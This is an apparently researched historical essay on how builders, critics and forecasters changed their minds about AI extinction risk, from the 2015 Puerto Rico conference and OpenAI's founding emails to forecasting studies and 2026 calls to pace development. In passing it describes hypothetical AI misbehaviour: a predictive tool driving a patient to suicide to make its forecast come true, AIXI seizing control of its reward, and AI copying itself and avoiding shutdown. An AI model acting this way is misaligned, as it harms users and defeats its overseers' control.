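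Russell answered the part about timing with a story from physics. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's confidence is not enough to rule out a breakthrough, but not that a breakthrough is likely. Many experts have been right to call something distant. As for malevolence, a machine could do enormous harm without it by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Yudkowsky wrote that the worrying scenario was not one in which AIs come to resent humans.

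In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the more immediate problem of jobs that AI would replace. In an essay that year, Yudkowsky quoted a comparison of Russell's that works as a reply. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in sixty years, nobody would shrug and say that sixty years was a long time. Mars might never have a large population, and if it did, people would have time to notice the crowding, whereas the aliens are certain to come and preparing for them might take all sixty years. Waiting makes sense if the problem will be easier to solve later and will give some warning, but not if a solution takes decades and people have to get it right the first time.

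Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, thought human-level AI was far away. He also argued that evolution gave people their desire to dominate, and that machines would not have it unless somebody built it in. Omohundro meant to answer this point by arguing that a machine could seek power because power is useful for its task. But his argument applies mainly to a machine that plans far ahead in pursuit of a goal, and LeCun doubted that designers would have much trouble giving such a machine safe objectives.

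Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer, objected on different grounds. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagined cheap assassination drones that anyone could print at home. People would be in the same danger whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI controlled the drones, so he thought society should concentrate on the devices that do physical harm. This advice is reasonable for drones but less helpful against a machine intelligent enough to find its own way of acting in the world, for example by paying or deceiving people. MIRI thought several participants in the discussion of Lanier's essay had misunderstood the standard argument and probably hadn't had time to read Bostrom's book.

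None of the three AI researchers had changed his mind by the end of 2025. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and he has graded his predictions every January since. In 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get regulations that would hurt their open-source competitors. LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He left Facebook's parent company a year later to develop a different kind of AI, because he did not believe language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

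### The Puerto Rico conference

In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell why his colleagues avoided the subject. They associated it with science fiction and with a fringe of people who mostly lacked technical credentials. They were also busy, and some took any talk of risk as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology. He thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested that about a dozen researchers work one out on a retreat of a week or two. He expected that publishing the framework and attracting government money would take several more years.

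The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded in 2014, held a conference in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. The group photo caption in its account of the meeting, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists nearly 80 people, including DeepMind's three founders, Ilya Sutskever of Google, Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Hanson, Hibbard and Musk. It does not list Goertzel, Wang or Loosemore. By then, the builders whom the risk advocates most wanted to reach worked for large companies.

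The organizers took several steps to make discussion easier. All three DeepMind founders sat on the scientific committee, with Norvig, Russell and both chairs of the AAAI's 2008–2009 panel, so builders were helping to run the meeting. The institute kept journalists out and forbade anyone to repeat another person's statements without permission. The program began with law and economics, which many researchers already considered respectable subjects. On Sunday morning speakers discussed only whether and when human-level AI would arrive, leaving its goals and consequences for the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman gave talks in that session, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Participants also had two hours each afternoon for conversation on the beach.

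The rule that let people speak freely also means there is no public record of who said what in the discussions. Some participants may have changed their minds there, but the best public evidence is what they signed and did afterward.

### What the open letter asked for

Russell drafted an open letter and was the first to sign it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports more than 70 signatories by January 11. When AI Magazine printed the letter later that year, under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed.

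The letter says that AI could bring huge benefits, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommends more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it does not call for a slowdown. The GBH commentary nevertheless said that the signatories wanted people to slow down because machines would no longer need humans.

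*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a longer paper attached to the letter, listed work that researchers could start on. The technical part covered how to prove that a system meets its specification, ensure that the specification is right, protect the system from attack, and let people correct it once it is running. An engineer who only cared about self-driving cars would have good reason to study all of these. Russell made the same point about value alignment. He thought household robots would need it long before anyone built a superintelligence, because a robot that didn't share its owner's values might cook the cat when the fridge was empty.

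The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what people believed. Yudkowsky signed, and so did Goertzel, who had attacked the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea" in 2010. Other signers included LeCun, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, years before those two became risk advocates. Horvitz and Selman could sign without changing their minds, because their AAAI panel had already combined skepticism about an intelligence explosion with support for safety research. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of supportive experts, is ambiguous in the same way, because it includes some people who had only said publicly that the subject was important and deserved further study.

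The letter let people agree about what to do next without agreeing about how dangerous AI was, so it is better described as common ground than as persuasion. But it did change how some of them acted. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of Musk's donation. In July the Future of Life Institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. One grant, of $1.5 million, went toward a research center led by Bostrom. Researchers apply for grants for many reasons, so the applications don't show that the applicants accepted the argument about AI risk. Still, most of the obstacles Russell had described in 2014 were social or financial, and the conference, the letter and the grants reduced several of them within a few months.

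The drawback of this approach was that it did not resolve the main disagreement. Someone could sign the letter, accept a grant to study robustness, and go on building more capable AI as fast as before. The letter presented progress in AI as a good thing.

### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, the risk advocates' main book, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post he called for government regulation and thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who headed the risk advocates' oldest institute.

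Three months later, on May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk to propose building AI. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own blog.

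In June Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including the two of them, would decide how to use the technology when that was not obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Altman had also suggested in his email that they hold back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would support it then. He may have been right, but this put building ahead of the restraint he had called for in public.

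Musk had invested in DeepMind early on, and the emails show how much he came to fear it. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In an email that OpenAI later published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, replied that several important ideas were still missing. PC Gamer asks whether Musk and his colleagues distrusted Demis Hassabis personally or just did not want Google to control AGI, and the emails contain some of both concerns.

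At the trial in April 2026, Musk gave a simpler explanation, saying that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had insulted him. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that when he told Page about his worries in 2015, Page predicted a utopia and called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Tegmark had described a similar argument between the two men in a 2017 book, so the conversation probably happened. But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, and it was Altman who proposed the laboratory. At most, the argument with Page convinced Musk that he could not trust Google with the technology. Musk had failed to persuade Page, and he responded by helping to create a competitor.

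Altman's testimony agrees with the emails on one point. He said that OpenAI began partly because its founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026). By then both men were parties to the case and had reason to present themselves well. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after two hours the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not help decide between their accounts.

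OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015, four months after DeepMind's ethics board met at one of Musk's companies. Musk had insisted on promising $1 billion because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff. To compete, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each the next day.

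### Why the same belief led people to build

Altman's reasoning in May 2015 was close to Legg's in 2008. Both thought that if somebody was going to build AGI anyway, the best thing a worried person could do was make sure careful people built it first. Legg had used this argument to justify starting DeepMind, and Altman and Musk now used it to justify competing with him.

Whether it works depends on what the new laboratory does to everyone else. In the formula for Legg's plan, q was the chance that the careful project finishes first, and s and r were the chances that its machine and a rival's would be safe. Let d be the amount by which the newcomer's competition lowers r. The newcomer improves the overall odds only if:

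q × (s − r) > (1 − q) × d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new laboratory has a 20% chance of finishing first, and that its machine would have a 30% chance of being safe, compared with 20% for its rivals' machines. The left side, the gain from the laboratory's greater care, is then 2 percentage points. If competition lowers the rivals' chance of being safe from 20% to 17%, the right side, the resulting loss, is 2.4 points, and not starting would have been better. A fairly small effect on the rivals can cancel out a large advantage in care, because they are still more likely to finish first. In his email, Altman considered whether anyone could stop AI, but not whether a new competitor would speed it up.

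The founders also feared both that an AGI might have bad goals and that one company or person might control it, which had been Hibbard's main worry since 2001. These fears call for different remedies, and the founders' public plan mostly addressed control. They intended to spread the technology widely, and Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told Wired in 2016 that if many agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any bad actor in check. That does nothing to give any of the agents good goals. Yudkowsky had written in 2015 that it won't matter much whether nice or bad people build advanced AI first, "if even the nice people don't know how to make nice AIs".

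On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents put a version of this objection to Musk, warning him that publishing AI research would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The correspondent included an essay from Slate Star Codex, and Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Within an hour, Sutskever had fairly summarized the argument that, if a hard takeoff is possible and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but said that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

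The critic probably didn't change the founders' minds, though they seemed to concede quickly. They already held the more cautious view in private. Altman had written the previous June that they would keep discussing what to publish, and in November he had proposed that the board approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity. The critic may have led them to state this view more clearly, but did not lead them to correct the public impression that openness was their answer to the danger.

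Musk later came to doubt the plan. In July 2026 he said that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance and that this had sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He cited the OpenAI staff who had left to found Anthropic, which became another leader in the field. He did not conclude that he should stop building AI, and he was running his own AI company at the time.

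## What has changed minds about AI risk since 2015

So far, most explanations of why people did or did not change their minds rest on a few people's own accounts. The evidence since 2015 is better. A prominent critic of the Singularity Institute explained in detail why he gave up his objections, and researchers have measured people's estimates before and after they argued. AI also improved quickly enough to test some of the builders' assumptions about how much time they had.

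### Karnofsky's objections and the missing experts

Holden Karnofsky, a funder and never a builder, explained in May 2012 why his charity evaluator, GiveWell, would not recommend the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's own goal was dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built a superintelligence with a "Friendly" utility function and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

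Karnofsky thought a "tool" that only displays its advice and reasoning would be safer than an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions. He had described a tool like this, similar to Google Maps, to Jaan Tallinn the year before. Tallinn had warned that competition would push developers toward agents. Karnofsky now answered that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to beat their rivals would not slow down to use the institute's theory either.

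Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and said the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. He had admitted much the same to Goertzel a few months earlier.

Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he argued that a tool would need most of the same parts as an agent, including a model of the world and a way to search for plans, so its builders would need the same safety skills. Explaining a plan to a person is also difficult. A chess program's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. Designers might reward the tool for predictions that people understand and that come true, but a commenter had shown how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide,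 which fulfills the prediction and ends the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain. He also pointed out that leading AI researchers had proposed many different solutions to the problem, and none of those he listed had proposed this one. He said in passing that one theorist, Marcus Hutter, had changed his mind after talking with people from the institute, realizing that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward. Hutter's 2005 book had already discussed an AI manipulating the people who reward it, so it is unclear how much those conversations added.

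The exchange did not persuade Karnofsky, but by early 2015 he believed that the danger was real. In September 2016 he published a summary of his reasons and a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had given the most weight to how few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. He assumed that the experts knew of strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them, and his best guess was that these concerned tools and agents.

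Karnofsky began to doubt that AI researchers had hidden counterarguments after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message was very similar to the institute's but clearer, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of praise, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and the critics' arguments did not seem compelling. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

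An example with invented numbers shows how a book's reception could move someone who already knew its arguments. Suppose Karnofsky was 80% sure that experts had strong counterarguments. If they did, there was a 10% chance that a widely discussed book would fail to draw them out. If they did not, there was a 90% chance that no strong counterarguments would appear. After seeing none, he should believe:

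chance that they exist = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = about 31%

This reasoning makes the risk argument harder to dismiss but does not show that the argument is right. It also depends on Karnofsky's judgment of the critics, since Rodney Brooks and Yann LeCun did give reasons for not worrying.

Technical progress affected his views too. Reinforcement learning made it look easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and deep learning made it look very hard to get a machine to display its reasoning clearly. He had known both were possible but had thought them unlikely. Tallinn's prediction has since come true, as companies have turned models that answer questions into agents that write and run code.

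Karnofsky changed his mind partly because he had come to trust the effective altruists, a community devoted to doing as much good as possible, many of whom took AI risk seriously. In the summary of *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that his changes of view had been driven partly "by each other", and that he was not certain they were correct.

His actions changed too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder he then led, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and he joined OpenAI's board. The grant notice disclosed that he lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. He left the funder in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving, its current name, and joined Anthropic the following year. Like Legg and Altman, he came to believe AI was dangerous and then supported people who were building it.

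### Two attempts to make the groups converge

Arguments between builders and risk advocates were often bad-tempered and ended early. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has twice tested whether better conditions lead to agreement. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity in four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. The participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two.

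At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group had moved the other much. Critics thought the test was too weak. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments before and had too many other questions to answer. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he was unprepared to tell intelligent people who thought AI was mostly hype why it mattered.

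The second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, dealt with these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The skeptics read essays by Karnofsky, by then one of the advocates. Everyone argued on a private forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's view. Moderators stepped in when people became combative.

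The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
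| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned people lowered their estimates, and three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in AI had just signed a public statement warning about extinction. Only one of the six clearly cited a substantive argument, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

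The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what had happened to large animals when a more intelligent species appeared. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century does not explain it either.

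Participants and moderators also came up with about 250 possible cruxes, events that might settle part of the disagreement by 2030. To judge a crux, the researchers asked how much each person's estimate would move if the event happened and if it did not. The two answers have to average out to the person's present estimate:

present estimate = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it does not

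In one of the study's illustrations, a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some warning sign at 20%. The skeptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.41% if it did not. This would be a fairly informative question by the study's standards, yet the skeptic would still be far from 25% after seeing the sign.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Many skeptics said that such demonstrations would change their views more than theory would. Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Karnofsky had relied on other people's reactions in much the same way.

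The researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement, and probably for having already thought about the issue, so open-minded beginners might have changed their views more. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Still, the study makes it harder to believe that Goertzel and Yudkowsky would have agreed if they had been more patient with each other.

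The groups may have disagreed less about what to do. Several skeptics considered even a 1% risk far too high, and one thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

### Have events brought the forecasters together?

Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to trust the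 superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but it does not show that the experts are right about extinction.

Both groups have since raised their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17.

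The two surveys asked different people different questions, so this does not prove that events persuade better than arguments. The panel also rated AI's importance, not its danger. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Goertzel came to expect very fast progress without becoming more willing to wait.

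### Who is easiest to persuade?

People with no public position to defend ought to be easier to persuade than people who have argued for years, and a public event at Harvard in March 2026 fits this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience for a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin raised objections for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went on largely unimpeded.

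This survey matched each person's answers before and after, which the 2011 vote at Jane Street did not. The average estimate among 89 people rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

One of the two surveyors co-wrote the book and gave the talk, and people who come to a talk about a book with that title are not typical. They answered the second survey immediately afterward, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. They may also have felt some pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous. But pressure alone would not easily explain why the effect was smaller among those who knew more. The experts had probably heard the arguments already.

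AI researchers are often newcomers to this subject too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, which resemble the sides of Karnofsky's dispute with Yudkowsky. One group saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea about shared intermediate goals that Muehlhauser and Goertzel had debated in 2012.

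Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his evidence is limited. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Nor does unfamiliarity explain the views of Loosemore and Goertzel, who knew the literature well and rejected it.

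Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, including one by Russell and an alarming near-term scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result suggests that unfamiliarity with the argument is not the only reason researchers reject it. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

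### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

The best-known reversals came from two founders of modern neural network research. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

Hinton gave MIT Technology Review his technical reasons that month. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. He concluded that these systems might have a better way of learning than the brain does. They could also share knowledge much faster than people, who have to explain things to one another in words. If 10,000 copies of a model each learn something different, they can combine the changes to their connections so that every copy knows all of it.

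Hinton had accepted part of the risk argument by 2015. Raffi Khatchadourian, who profiled Bostrom for the New Yorker that year, heard Hinton tell Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Hinton also said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So by 2023 he had changed his mind mainly about how soon human-level AI would arrive. New capabilities made a danger he already recognized seem close, much as progress had made the problem urgent for Russell in 2014.

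Yoshua Bengio gave a similar account on his website in August 2023. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but after using ChatGPT and its successor he thought it might take between 5 and 20 years. He wrote that he had heard the safety arguments years earlier but had not felt he needed to act on them. He also described how hard it was to accept that the work of his whole career might turn out to be harmful.

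Both men acted on their new views. Hinton quit his job, though he was 75 and said he had been planning to retire anyway. Bengio shifted his research to AI safety and in 2025 founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. His proposal resembles the "tool AI" that Karnofsky defended in 2012, and some of Yudkowsky's objections to that idea also apply to it.

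New capabilities did not persuade everyone. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he was not alarmed. He had doubts about language models, so he did not see GPT-4 as evidence that human-level AI was near. The old arguments still mattered, because once Hinton and Bengio believed that human-level AI was coming soon, they drew on those arguments to understand what to fear.

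### What the builders said and did, 2023–2026

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The 2015 open letter had not mentioned extinction. But the statement did not show that every signer had changed their mind. Altman had given a similar warning in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and all three companies went on building more powerful models after signing.

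By 2026 some builders were asking for limits on speed. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI that helps to build better AI, which is the second step of the risk advocates' old argument. Axios reported in December that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called in September for a slowdown, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed him.

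Amodei published his plan in November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. The plan is a move toward the risk advocates, who had wanted builders to stop and check before a machine could improve itself. But this wait is very different from Yudkowsky's demand that builders solve the problem of goals first.

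Skeptics think such statements serve the companies. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, and a large company can follow expensive safety rules more easily than a small competitor can. Andrew Ng made this accusation in 2023. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

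The companies do have these interests, and their leaders' words alone cannot show how worried they are. But the theory does not explain why Legg described the danger in 2008, before he had a company to protect, or why Hinton spoke out after giving up his job. The waiting period would also apply to the leading laboratories. Self-interest may have influenced the leaders' choice of remedy more than their belief in the danger, since each asked for rules that would bind competitors too. However, someone sincerely worried about a race would ask for the same rules.

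Actions that require personal sacrifice are better evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the resignation. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

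Coxon and Hubinger both took the risk of extinction seriously but made different decisions about where to work. On October 8 Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies. Legg had argued in 2008 that the safety of the first powerful AGI depends on who builds it. By that reasoning, the most worried employees should stay.
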